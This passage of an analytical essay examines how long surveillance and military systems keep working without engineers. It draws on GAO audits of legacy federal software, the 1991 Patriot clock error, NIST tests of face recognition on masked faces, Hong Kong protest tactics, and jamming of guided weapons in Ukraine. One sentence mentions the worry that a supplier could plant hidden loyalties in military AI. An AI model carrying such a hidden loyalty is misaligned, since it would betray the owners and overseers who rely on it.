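The lag between open and closed models hardly matters for most surveillance. A police force that wants to transcribe phone calls, translate messages or summarize a million reports needs only a model that does the job well enough, even if a better closed one exists. Suppose a closed model first becomes good enough at transcribing a regional dialect on 1 January, and the police have a comparable open model by about 1 May. Any integration work after that would have been needed with the closed model too, so the closed supplier's refusal spares the dialect's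 speakers about four months of automated listening. That delay is worth something to them, but it happens only once for each capability.

The lag matters more in a direct contest with an opponent who has the newer model. A military hacking team could lose to defenders whose AI finds and closes security holes first. Ordinary people under surveillance seldom have comparable defenses.

An average lag of four months may also be misleading for police work. An open model could be level with closed ones at summarizing text and a year behind at following a suspect through hours of video. The gap would also grow if every developer of strong open models stopped publishing while closed models kept improving. McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories have reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. If so, closed suppliers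 might widen the gap by making their outputs harder to collect. But a wider gap would only delay the police's access to new capabilities, and they would keep everything they had already downloaded.

### The case for publishing weights anyway

Meta might have changed little for the PLA by keeping Llama to itself. The patents in Haver's study name several Chinese models, including ChatGLM and Qwen, and the PLA took up DeepSeek quickly in early 2025. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Withholding Llama would have mattered more if the Chinese models had been much worse, or if other developers had also held back.

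Open weights also protect users from the supplier. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, triples its prices or comes under orders from a hostile government. A human rights group can analyse testimony without sending it to a company that might have to hand it over. Small countries have reason to want the same protection, since most will never train a leading model and would otherwise depend on a few American or Chinese suppliers. The PLA's writers likewise value DeepSeek because it reduces reliance on foreign technology.

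This independence matters most when a supplier is abusing its position. If all the strong models ran on a few companies' computers, those companies, or a government that controlled them, could decide which newspapers, opposition parties and unions had access. Open weights also help with Forethought's worry that a single supplier could plant hidden loyalties in military AI, because an owner with the weights can test a model and replace it without asking permission. Developers who publish weights can't offer this protection to hospitals and withhold it from the police, so engineers who object to police use have to say so before the weights are released.

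## Old military and government software that still runs, and the Patriot clock error of 1991

A state that copies a model's weights can keep them for decades, but modern AI models are too new for anyone to know how long they stay useful. Ordinary government software has a longer record. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined their oldest systems three times since 2016. Some of those systems date from the early 1960s.

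### How old the systems are

The two oldest systems in GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), both about 56 years old at the time, hold the tax records of individuals and businesses. The one for individuals, the Individual Master File, covers roughly 230 million accounts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses it to assess tax and issue refunds. Its programmers wrote it in assembly language, a low-level code that is hard to maintain and usually runs on only one make of computer. Its funding for 2016 was $13.6 million.

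The same audit brought brief publicity to the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which the US Air Force uses to send emergency messages, including launch orders, to missile crews, bombers and other nuclear forces. SACCS had 175 users, cost $5.6 million in 2016, and ran on a 1970s IBM computer that stored data on 8-inch floppy disks. A Pentagon spokeswoman said it was still in use because "it still works", according to International Business Times. The Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage in June 2019.

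GAO's *Agencies Need to Develop Modernization Plans for Critical Legacy Systems* (2019) lists ten critical systems, the oldest of them 51 years old. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) covers eleven, which are 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight of the eleven use old programming languages such as assembly and COBOL, a business language from around 1960. The number of people who can work in these languages is shrinking.

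These ages can overstate how old the code is. The 2016 list includes Compass, a military planning system that the Pentagon called 52 years old. Compass is written in Java, a language first released in 1995, so its code was at most 21 years old, though the programme may be older. Similarly, the Air Force started SACCS in 1963 and had it fully operational by January 1968, according to Task & Purpose, but the IBM model it runs on came out in 1976. Assembly code rarely moves easily between machines, so somebody probably wrote or rewrote SACCS for that computer, which still leaves about 40 years of service.

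### Running without development, and running without engineers

A system can go without development, meaning that nobody adds to it or improves it, while engineers still repair it every week. The ages of these systems therefore don't show that old software runs by itself. Most of GAO's evidence concerns development rather than repair.

Federal agencies divide their computing budgets between development and "operations and maintenance". In 2016 GAO found that 5,233 of the government's roughly 7,000 computing investments, about three-quarters, spent all their money on operations and maintenance and none on development. This is good evidence that software can stay in service without being improved. However, the maintenance budget pays programmers to fix faults and technicians to replace parts, so the finding doesn't show that any of these systems ran without engineers.

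Spending figures can also understate the engineering done on an old system. Sentry, which the federal Bureau of Prisons uses to track inmates, dates from 1981. Development accounts for $9.8 million of its estimated lifetime cost of $571.5 million, or less than 2%. Yet in 2012 the bureau updated Sentry's operating system and database and modified its COBOL programs to match. Either that work cost very little or the bureau counted much of it as maintenance.

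Justin Oakes, who works in Air Force public affairs, writes that the central computer of SACCS had run without interruption for more than 40 years, but people were still maintaining and developing the system around it. Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019) describes young Air Force programmers who constantly updated its software, mostly the parts that missile crews and other users see. Technicians repaired its circuit boards under microscopes, sometimes spending hours replacing a single copper wire.

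The tax systems also needed people to move their decades-old programs onto new machines and check that they still worked. By 2016 the IRS had moved the Individual Master File to a mainframe from 2010. Of the two tax-processing systems on the 2025 list, one was 59 years old with hardware no more than a year old, and the other was 51 years old with hardware no more than six months old.

The best candidate for a system that runs without engineers is one that helps the Department of the Interior operate dams and power plants. In 2025 its software and oldest hardware were both 23 years old, and no vendor supported any part of it. The effect is close to that of a supplier's engineers refusing to work on it. But the department's own staff may have maintained it, so this case shows only that the system could run without its suppliers.

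A hardware failure can also stop an unattended system whose software still works. In June 2015 a hardware failure stopped the State Department from processing visas for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000, GAO reported. The outage lasted that long even though engineers were available to fix it.

### Who could replace the people who know the old code

An owner whose engineers refused to maintain one of these systems would struggle to replace it in time. The Federal Aviation Administration's projects to modernize air traffic control take more than 12 years on average, according to GAO. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing 28 of the 65 government systems they had named in 2019 as most in need of modernization. The IRS planned to complete a key phase of its replacement for the Individual Master File by March 2015, then postponed parts of that phase to 2020 or later.

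The owner would do better to look for new people. The Social Security Administration found that most of the employees who built its pension system were ready to retire and that training newcomers took a long time, so it rehired retirees. The Air Force hired civilians to repair SACCS because airmen would have needed years of training to do the work as well. These workers have what Silver calls marketplace bargaining power, and unlike airmen, they can resign.

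The leverage of the engineers who maintain an old system depends on how soon something breaks. If all the SACCS repairers resigned, the Air Force could keep going until it ran out of working spares. Outsiders don't know whether that would take a week or several years. An agency needs only a handful of these specialists, and can offer a retired programmer a good deal of money. Old code probably makes them slower to replace, but the agency can shorten the delay by keeping spare parts, writing good manuals and training an apprentice before anyone objects.

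### Lehman's law, and where it applies

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied successive releases of an IBM operating system, proposed in 1974 that a program in use becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. He later limited this to programs that are part of a real-world activity. A payroll program has to change when pay scales and tax rules do, while a program that calculates square roots can stay the same forever because the right answers don't change.

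Under Lehman's law, an unchanged program becomes less satisfactory because its surroundings change or its users come to expect more. On an identical machine, the program still does exactly what it did on its first day. This makes the law hard to test, because when an old program still satisfies its owner, a defender of the law can say that its surroundings must have stayed the same. The law is more useful for asking what would have to change before a particular system stopped being good enough.

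The tax files are a good example of the law. Congress often changes rates, credits and deductions, so a program that calculated last year's tax would be little use this year, however reliably it ran. Criminals also change their methods, and GAO reported that the Individual Master File's outdated code made it difficult for the IRS to add technical defences against identity theft and refund fraud. If the programmers had stopped work in 2016, the file would have kept processing returns for a while, but it would have processed more and more of them incorrectly.

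SACCS fits the law less well. Its job of carrying short, standard messages from a few command posts to a known set of users has changed little since 1968. Its hardware has also stayed much the same, so its programmers rarely have to adapt the code to a new machine. It also has no internet address, which the officer in charge of it counted as a security advantage. One agency told GAO that it keeps an old system off every network to protect it, because the system can't take software updates. Isolation makes patches less urgent, although unpatched security holes have harmed police and prison systems that attackers could reach.

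Old software lasts longest when it does a fixed task on fixed hardware and an isolated network. Few policing systems meet all three conditions. A police database has to exchange records with courts, vehicle registries and camera networks, and any of these can change its format. A border gate that checks passport numbers against a list comes closer, because clerks can make the daily updates to the list without changing the program.

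### How the Patriot lost time

A fixed program can fail suddenly when its owner gives it a new task, as the US Army's Patriot missile system did. Its engineers designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. They expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at each site. During the Gulf War the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound, and left it running in one position for days.

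On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud and did not fire. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Another 97 people were wounded, according to *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the computer converted time.

When the Patriot's radar picked up something that looked like a Scud, the software used its speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then examined only a small window, called the range gate, around that position. If the object was in that window, the system confirmed that it was a Scud and could fire.

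The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment a soldier switched the system on. To predict a position, the software had to convert that whole number into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. Computers work in binary, and a tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form. The Patriot's computer dated from the 1970s and had only 24 bits for each number. If it kept 23 binary places after the point and dropped the rest, it stored a tenth as

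838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046.

Each tenth of a second was therefore too short by about 0.0000000954 seconds, or roughly a ten-millionth. A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 tenths, so the error after 100 hours was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

This matches the 0.3433 seconds in GAO's figures. A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The table below gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the resulting shift of the window. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours, and the last column extends that measurement in proportion to running time, as GAO did.

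| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Army said the Patriot would lose a Scud once the window had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then the radar was searching well over half a kilometre from the right place.

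The distances in the table are based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At the slower speed, the shift after 100 hours would have been about 575 metres. Both this distance and the table's 100-hour figure are more than four times the 137 metres that GAO lists at the 20-hour limit.

### Fifteen days to deliver a correction, 90 seconds to restart

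The Army had known about the problem for two weeks before the attack. Its Patriot office in Alabama received the Israeli measurements on 11 February and released corrected software five days later. But it then had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime, which took another ten days, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Soldiers at Dhahran could have kept their battery working without the new software by switching the system off and on again, which reset the clock to zero and removed the error. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and required no programming. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift at or below 20% and put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. Installing the corrected software meant shutting the system down for one or two hours, as much downtime as two to four weeks of these restarts.

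The crew did not know that they needed to do this. On 21 February the Patriot office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not tell them how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. They had the data to calculate the 20-hour limit, because a 20% shift at eight hours scales to 50% at twenty, but they did not do the calculation.

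A restart would have given the Patriot battery a chance to fire, but it could not have guaranteed that the battery would destroy the Scud. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the documents reviewed did not support the Army project manager's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds.

Without a restart, the Patriot stayed useful against Scuds for about 20 hours. If a soldier had restarted it three times a day, this fault would never have stopped it. If every Patriot programmer had gone on strike on 11 February, the result at Dhahran would have been the same, because their correction arrived too late. Users had also noticed the problem without the programmers' help. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, while American commanders had refused, fearing the recorders might shut the system down.

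The clock error was only one fault, and soldiers could clear it themselves by restarting the system. Programmers modified the Patriot's software six times during the war as the Army learned how Scuds flew, and soldiers could not have made those changes. A long strike by the programmers might have hurt the Army badly, even though a short one would have made no difference to the clock.

Working around a fault without a patch also depends on the weapon's operators remembering their instructions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet. In response, the Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before the system fired. A tactical director later ordered launchers back to ready as a preparation, and the system automatically fired on another friendly aircraft. He either did not know this would happen or forgot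 under pressure, according to a 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human control over lethal weapons.

### Fixed rules and learned models

The Patriot and Aegis, a US Navy system that defends ships, follow rules that programmers wrote. ARI argues that in such weapons a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why, whereas a trained model's designers can't reliably predict when unfamiliar conditions will make it fail.

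How long a program can run unattended depends on how many things in the world have to stay the same for it to keep working. Predictable output doesn't really distinguish old software from a model with fixed weights, because the model can also give the same answer to the same input every time.

A fixed rule for defending a ship can depend on a few measurements, such as the speed, height and course of an approaching object. An enemy can't easily change these, because a missile still has to fly quickly towards the ship. A model that finds vehicles in aerial images depends on far more, including the landscape, the season, the camera, the paint, and other things its designers may not have noticed. Some of these change on their own, and an enemy can change others in an afternoon, for example by covering vehicles with tarpaulins.

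Project Maven ran into this problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to ARI, its image-recognition software had been trained mainly on images from Afghanistan and was of little use when the US military tried to monitor refugees in Ukraine. The military had to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data. The software had too few examples of the places the refugees were moving through, and they had not tried to deceive it.

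A weapon with fixed rules should therefore usually keep working longer without engineers than one with a trained model, provided that its task stays narrow. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody has left both kinds without engineers and compared them, and the Patriot needed six modifications within months of facing a new kind of missile. Fixed rules can also fail more abruptly. For example, a model may still recognize a slightly unfamiliar lorry that falls just outside every written rule.

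The case for fixed rules is weaker when we consider how quickly a state can replace its engineers. An outsider can often read the rules and find the mistake. GAO's auditors, who had not written the Patriot's software, examined its assembly code, confirmed the cause of the failure and checked the Army's correction by doing the calculations themselves. Nobody can repair a trained model by finding a faulty line of code, but its owner may not need to understand its mistakes to fix them. New engineers can collect fresh examples and retrain it, using skills that are now much more common than assembly programming. A state might therefore replace the people who retrain its drone software sooner than it could replace the last few experts on an old missile computer.

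Many surveillance tasks require a trained model rather than hand-written rules. Programmers spent decades trying to write rules that would reliably recognize a face in a photograph, but trained models did far better. A police force that wants cameras to pick people out of a crowd has to use a model and accept however long it lasts.

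## Face recognition, masks and the decay of models

A face-recognition model becomes less useful as the faces on camera drift from those in its training photographs. In 2020 this happened almost everywhere at once, when people put on masks against COVID-19. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from companies around the world, measured how badly masks affected existing software and how far newer versions recovered.

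### How a camera recognizes a face

The software first finds a face in the picture. A model then turns the face into a vector, a list of numbers. Engineers have trained the model to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. The same model converts each photograph that a clerk adds to the watchlist, and the system compares the vector of every new face with all the stored ones.

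Write f(x) for the vector of a new image x, and g₁ to g_N for the stored vectors of N people. The system raises an alarm when

max s(f(x), gᵢ) ≥ T,

where s is a similarity score, the maximum is over everyone on the list, and T is a threshold that the owner chooses. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, give an example in which the software loses track of a woman called Marcia partway through a video and searches for her three times. One search gives Marcia a score of 4.498. The other two put a different woman, Mary, on top, with scores of 3.142 and 2.901. With a threshold of 4.0 the system correctly names Marcia and ignores Mary. If the owner lowered the threshold to 3.0, the system would report Mary as well.

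NIST calls it a "miss" when a system fails to match someone who is on the list, and a "false alarm" when it matches a person to somebody else's entry. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Police investigating after an event can do without a threshold, because an analyst can look through the closest candidates by hand.

### What can drift

Let X be the input to a model, such as a photograph, and Y the correct label, such as a name. Concept drift in the broad sense means that their joint distribution changes over time, so that P_t(X, Y) at one date differs from P_u(X, Y) at another. The joint distribution is a product,

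P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X),

and either factor can change. If P(X) changes, the model sees different kinds of pictures, but each picture still means what it used to. If P(Y | X) changes, the same picture now has a different correct label. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call a change in P(X) alone "covariate shift" and use "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y | X).

Masks change a face recognition model's inputs. A photograph of Marcia in a mask is still a photograph of Marcia, but it looks unlike the pictures the model was trained on. A model that flags likely protesters by their clothes faces a different problem, because what the same clothes indicate can change. In May 2019 a yellow hard hat on a Hong Kong street probably belonged to a builder, but by August it often belonged to a protester.

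The kind of change affects how much work a repair takes. After a change in meaning, somebody has to decide on the new labels. When only the inputs change, engineers can sometimes make the examples they need. NIST drew masks onto millions of existing photographs with a free software toolkit, and a developer could do the same with training photographs already labelled with names.

### How fast models get worse in general

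In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it on later data. They divided the model's error at each age by its error when new, so a ratio of 2 meant the error had doubled.

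The models got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the team had excluded datasets with abrupt changes. The 91% includes gradual declines that someone running a model unattended might tolerate, and some models' errors hardly changed for several years. One neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. How long a model lasts therefore depends on the model as well as on changes in the world, and a good first year is weak evidence that the model will work well in the next.

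Some tasks change much faster. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a model that predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Its ROC-AUC, a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks. Retraining every quarter recovered most of the loss, but without it the model was useful for well under a year.

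An owner with few engineers may not need them every quarter. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to compare fixed retraining schedules with a policy of intervening only when a model's reliability warranted it. The selective policy could keep reliability steadier at a much lower cost. The owner can also choose a model that decays slowly. Holzinger and Colletti tested 21 image models on American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The models that relied on fine, local detail were the most accurate on portraits from their training period but degraded fastest as hair and clothing changed. Models that reused general features from earlier training on other pictures started out less accurate and declined more slowly.

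Those models only had to tell male students from female ones, and none of this work measures how well a system recognizes individuals. Faces as a whole probably change much less than forum posts do. A model that identifies people can rely on the shape of the eyes and nose, which doesn't change with hairstyles and fashion.

### Ageing is mostly a problem with the photograph

Individual faces do change. By 2019 the best software made few errors on good photographs, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed much of the remaining error to long-term ageing, facial injuries and poor images. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that NIST's current one-to-one tests include a separate category for photographs taken at least twelve years apart.

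Unlike masks, ageing doesn't change the range of faces a model has to recognise, because a city always has people of every age. Instead, the photographs on the watchlist become outdated and need replacing. If everyone renews an identity card every ten years and the renewals are spread evenly, the average photograph is five years old and none is older than ten. An identity-card office can therefore keep a watchlist current while the model's engineers are on strike. People who go abroad or into hiding may never renew, but the police can photograph anyone they arrest.

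### The masks of 2020

Masks were harder for the software to handle because they suddenly covered most of the face. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, published in July, tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before mid-March, not expecting NIST to try them on masked faces. The researchers drew masks onto border-crossing photographs and compared them with unmasked photographs from the same travellers' visa and immigration applications, using 6.2 million images of a million people. They reported error rates at thresholds that let through no more than one impostor in 100,000.

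The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% with the mask that covered most of the face. Some other algorithms that had missed fewer than 1% of unmasked faces missed between 20% and 50% of the masked ones.

This is close to a natural experiment, because the pandemic determined what changed and when, while the old algorithms stayed the same. It is better than most natural experiments because NIST could compare the same photographs with and without a mask. But recognising people in a real crowd would probably be harder, since the digital masks fit every face neatly and have no patterns, and the travellers were mostly looking at the camera.

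In November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported on 65 algorithms that NIST had received since mid-March. Their median miss rate on masked faces was about 25% lower than the earlier group's, and some developers had cut their miss rates by as much as a factor of ten. A chart in the NIST slides *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) shows a fall from 43% before March to 5% in July. So at least one good repair took roughly four months, counting from mid-March, to reach NIST, and a police force would have needed more time to buy and install it.

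The best results changed much less. Even in November, the most accurate algorithms missed about 5% of faces behind the largest mask, and a few pre-pandemic versions were still among the best. Several newer ones missed between 10% and 40%. Owners of fragile algorithms needed help at once, but those who happened to have a robust older one could have skipped the round of updates.

That help came from the engineers who develop the algorithms, mainly in company laboratories and a few universities. NIST did not know which of them had worked on masks, so some of the improvement may have come from general progress in the algorithms. The police forces that used the software did not have to do the research.

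The suppliers' engineers still had little collective leverage over a government that could buy elsewhere. If one company's staff had refused to adapt its algorithm, a customer could have looked for another supplier in NIST's free public rankings. By March 2026 NIST had ranked more than 350 one-to-one algorithms, according to Biometric Update. The newcomer Iris ID came 112th in one category, with a miss rate of 1.08% at a false match rate of one in a million. That might be good enough for a customer whose preferred supplier can't get its staff to do the work.

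Changing algorithms takes some work. One model generally can't compare its vectors with another's, so the owner has to run every watchlist photograph through the new model. NIST's 2024 video test allowed at most 1.5 seconds per photograph on a single processor core, so a list of 48,000 people with one photograph each would take at most 20 hours. A technician can start the job and leave it running. But if the owner has kept only the vectors, someone will have to collect the photographs again.

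### What has improved since

*FRTE Face Masks Effects*, from the supplier Neurotechnology, relays the newest mask figures available, NIST's results as of December 2023. At one false match in a million, a stricter standard than in the 2020 reports, the best algorithm missed 0.60% of masked faces. The best result without masks was 0.13%. Masks still raised the miss rate more than fourfold, but the 2023 rate with masks was only about twice the 2020 rate without them.

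Searches against a large list have improved too. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that suppliers still compete hard for these customers.

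Video is closer to street surveillance than passport photographs are. Hom and colleagues compared the best software of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in a concourse, and from 24% to 3% in a sports arena. In a separate long-range test, the software could recognize people 300 metres away but did much worse at 650 metres and beyond.

An owner who kept the 2015 software would have missed these gains, but the system would still have found about two-thirds of the people on its list in that concourse.

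### A thousand wanted people in a crowd

Suppose that 1,000 wanted people each pass a camera once, and the police watchlist has one photograph of each. At a miss rate of 0.3%, the system misses 3 of them. If everyone puts on a mask and the miss rate rises to 5%, it misses 50. That is nearly seventeen times as many misses, but the police still find 950 people instead of 997. An owner who considers the system useful as long as it finds more than 80% of them, as in the invented example at the start, would see no reason to call an engineer. With one of the fragile algorithms, at a miss rate of 43%, the system would find only 570 people, well below that threshold.

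False alarms are the larger burden even before anyone wears a mask. Suppose each comparison has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. The camera compares every innocent passer-by with 1,000 photographs, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000 ≈ 0.995%.

The system would wrongly flag about 995 of 100,000 innocent people. Masks reduce this number, usually by less than half in NIST's tests.

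The police might lower the threshold to detect some of the people they now miss. Suppose this cuts the miss rate from 5% to 3% but raises the false-match rate to 1 in 10,000. Both changes are invented, since the trade-off varies between algorithms. The table assumes that an officer spends five minutes checking each alarm, and leaves out the small reduction in false matches from masks.

| | Wanted people missed | Other people flagged | Officers' time on checks |
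|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 3 | 995 | 166 hours |
| Masks, same threshold | 50 | 995 | 162 hours |
| Masks, lower threshold | 30 | 9,517 | 874 hours |

The lower threshold finds 20 more wanted people but also flags about 8,500 more innocent people, roughly 425 for each additional wanted person found. Using it requires no engineers, but police need more than 700 extra hours to check the alarms. A force could avoid that work by acting on alarms without checking them, but it would then stop 9,517 innocent people.

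More cameras are another substitute for a better model. If a fragile algorithm misses a masked person 43% of the time, and its failures at different cameras are independent, it would miss the same person at all of three cameras only 0.43³ ≈ 8% of the time. But the failures may well be correlated. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if an algorithm systematically fails on masked faces. Every extra camera also brings more false alarms.

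The example probably makes the system look better than it is. NIST's mask tests compared one photograph with one other, and the researchers claimed only that the results give a first indication of how well the software would search a whole list.

### What protesters did in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's protesters were hiding their faces before the pandemic. During the 2019 demonstrations against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, they wore masks and goggles, held up umbrellas to block the view, and pointed lasers at cameras and police officers. They also covered or broke surveillance cameras. On 24 August some cut down "smart" lampposts with electric saws because they feared the lampposts could recognize faces. The government said they had no such function.

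Engineers could counter some of these measures better than others. A surgical mask leaves the eyes and forehead visible, and a better model can make more use of them. An umbrella can hide the whole face, and a broken camera produces no picture. Retraining can't recover information that never reached the model, so an engineer's refusal to retrain it wouldn't hinder the police in either case.

There is little evidence of how well these tactics worked. It isn't publicly known whether Hong Kong's police ran live face recognition on the crowds, so outsiders can't say how many identifications the protesters prevented. NIST's results are a poor guide to the effect of goggles and lasers, because its mask tests left the eyes uncovered and its video test excluded deliberate evasion. Masks did not stop officers from seizing people in the street, and the police eventually arrested more than 10,000 people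 over the protests.

### A ban instead of an update

On 4 October 2019 Hong Kong's government used a colonial-era emergency law to ban face coverings at protests, and the ban took effect the next day. Offenders risked a year in prison. The regulation also let police order people in public places to uncover their faces. A court struck down the ban that November, but in December 2020 Hong Kong's highest court upheld the ban on masks at protests.

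The government presented the ban as a way to deter violence, and it would have helped officers and people using ordinary cameras to identify faces, with or without a face-recognition system. As a response to drift, the ban would make faces recognisable to the existing model again without changing the model. It came into force in a day, while the repair recorded in NIST's chart took about four months.

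Enforcing a mask ban takes longer than enacting one. Protesters marched in masks that same weekend, and the police could not arrest all of them. The government had replaced a job for a few engineers with one that needed thousands of officers, each of whom could in principle refuse, as Sharp pointed out. The pandemic then weakened the ban further. In July 2020 Hong Kong made masks compulsory in public places, and a government that requires masks needs face recognition software that works on people wearing them.

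Making people uncover their faces does help with watchlist photographs. In NIST's tests, most algorithms gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches when both photographs showed a mask. In the crowd example, that would raise the expected number of false matches from about 1,000 to between 10,000 and 100,000. Police who want to refresh a watchlist therefore need photographs of bare faces, which they can take of people in custody or get from an identity-card office.

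They can also stop relying on faces. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's COVID-19 restrictions. The New York Times described a man in his twenties who went to a protest in Beijing in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in some bushes when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. He got home without being arrested. The next day the police called to say they had detected his phone near the protest, and twenty minutes later three officers were at his door.

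His disguise seems to have worked against the people following him, and perhaps against the cameras too. This is only one man's experience, but it shows that a state may depend little on keeping its face-recognition model current. A phone identifies itself to the network in the same way whatever its owner is wearing, so police who track phones don't need to retrain a model when someone changes disguise. They still need the phone company's records and officers willing to knock on the person's door.

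## Drones in Ukraine, and whether repression needs updates as often as war

The war between Russia and Ukraine offers the best evidence of how often automated weapons need engineers when an enemy is working hard to defeat them. Each side has laboratories, factories and captured examples of the other's weapons, whereas people who hide from police cameras mostly improvise with masks and umbrellas.

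### The decline of the Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers towards coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. Motion sensors track the shell's flight, and signals from GPS satellites correct the sensors' errors. A jammer can drown out those signals with noise or transmit false ones, and the shell then drifts off course.

Ukrainian researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 of these shells, which crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023, according to Kyiv Post. Confirmed hits fell from 55% in January to 7% in July and 6% in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. Spread evenly over seven months, that is a loss of about 27% of the remaining hit rate each month, since

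(6 / 55)^(1/7) ≈ 0.73.

The invented recognition system at the start lost 2% a month.

The percentages are less reliable than they look because the researchers relied on people who saw the shells land. They cautioned that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of them landed unobserved, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal. If a crew fires 100 shells and observers see 30 land, including 6 that hit the target, the confirmed hit rate is 6% of all the shells but 20% of those observed.

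The reported costs don't fit the hit rates either. At the worst point, one shell in 19 hit its target and a successful strike cost $1.9 million, which implies $100,000 a shell. At that price, the $300,000 reported for a successful strike in January would pay for three shells, a hit rate of 33%. But Defense One (2024) reported that Daniel Patt, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, has put the starting rate at 70%. The only point common to the accounts is that the rate ended below 10%.

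Jamming may not fully explain the misses. Kyiv Post points out that crews could also have missed because they had the wrong height for the target or skipped some of the laborious calculations the shell requires. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less accurate, and it is unclear why.

Ukrainian officials told the Post that they had reported the problem to Washington and got no response. Two artillery commanders said the military had stopped using Excalibur shells, according to The Japan Times (2024), and the United States stopped supplying them in late 2023. For a gun crew, a manufacturer that sends no fix is much like one whose engineers refuse to work. By that standard, Excalibur's unattended life against Russian jammers was well under a year. Its replacement time was close to zero for targets that ordinary shells could hit, because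 crews already had ordinary shells.

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, did get a fix. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks jamming had made some bombs miss by as much as three-quarters of a mile. The manufacturers delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, about two months after the fix. Still, more than 60% of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year.

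Jamming affected some weapons much less. The small GBU-39 bomb hit its target nearly 90% of the time when aircraft dropped it, and Britain's Storm Shadow missile can navigate by comparing the terrain below with a stored map. Ukraine also asked for old M26 rockets, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and have no guidance system to jam, so an army that can accept less precision doesn't need updates to counter jamming.

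### How long a drone's radio lasts

Patt has given two different figures for how long a Ukrainian radio works before Russia counters it. Defense One quoted him in March 2024 as saying about three weeks, after which engineers have to reprogram the radio or change its signal. Two months later, The New York Times quoted him as saying about three months. An owner that needed two months to replace its engineers could keep its radios working in the meantime if the second figure is right, but not if the first is. Patt also estimated that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks.

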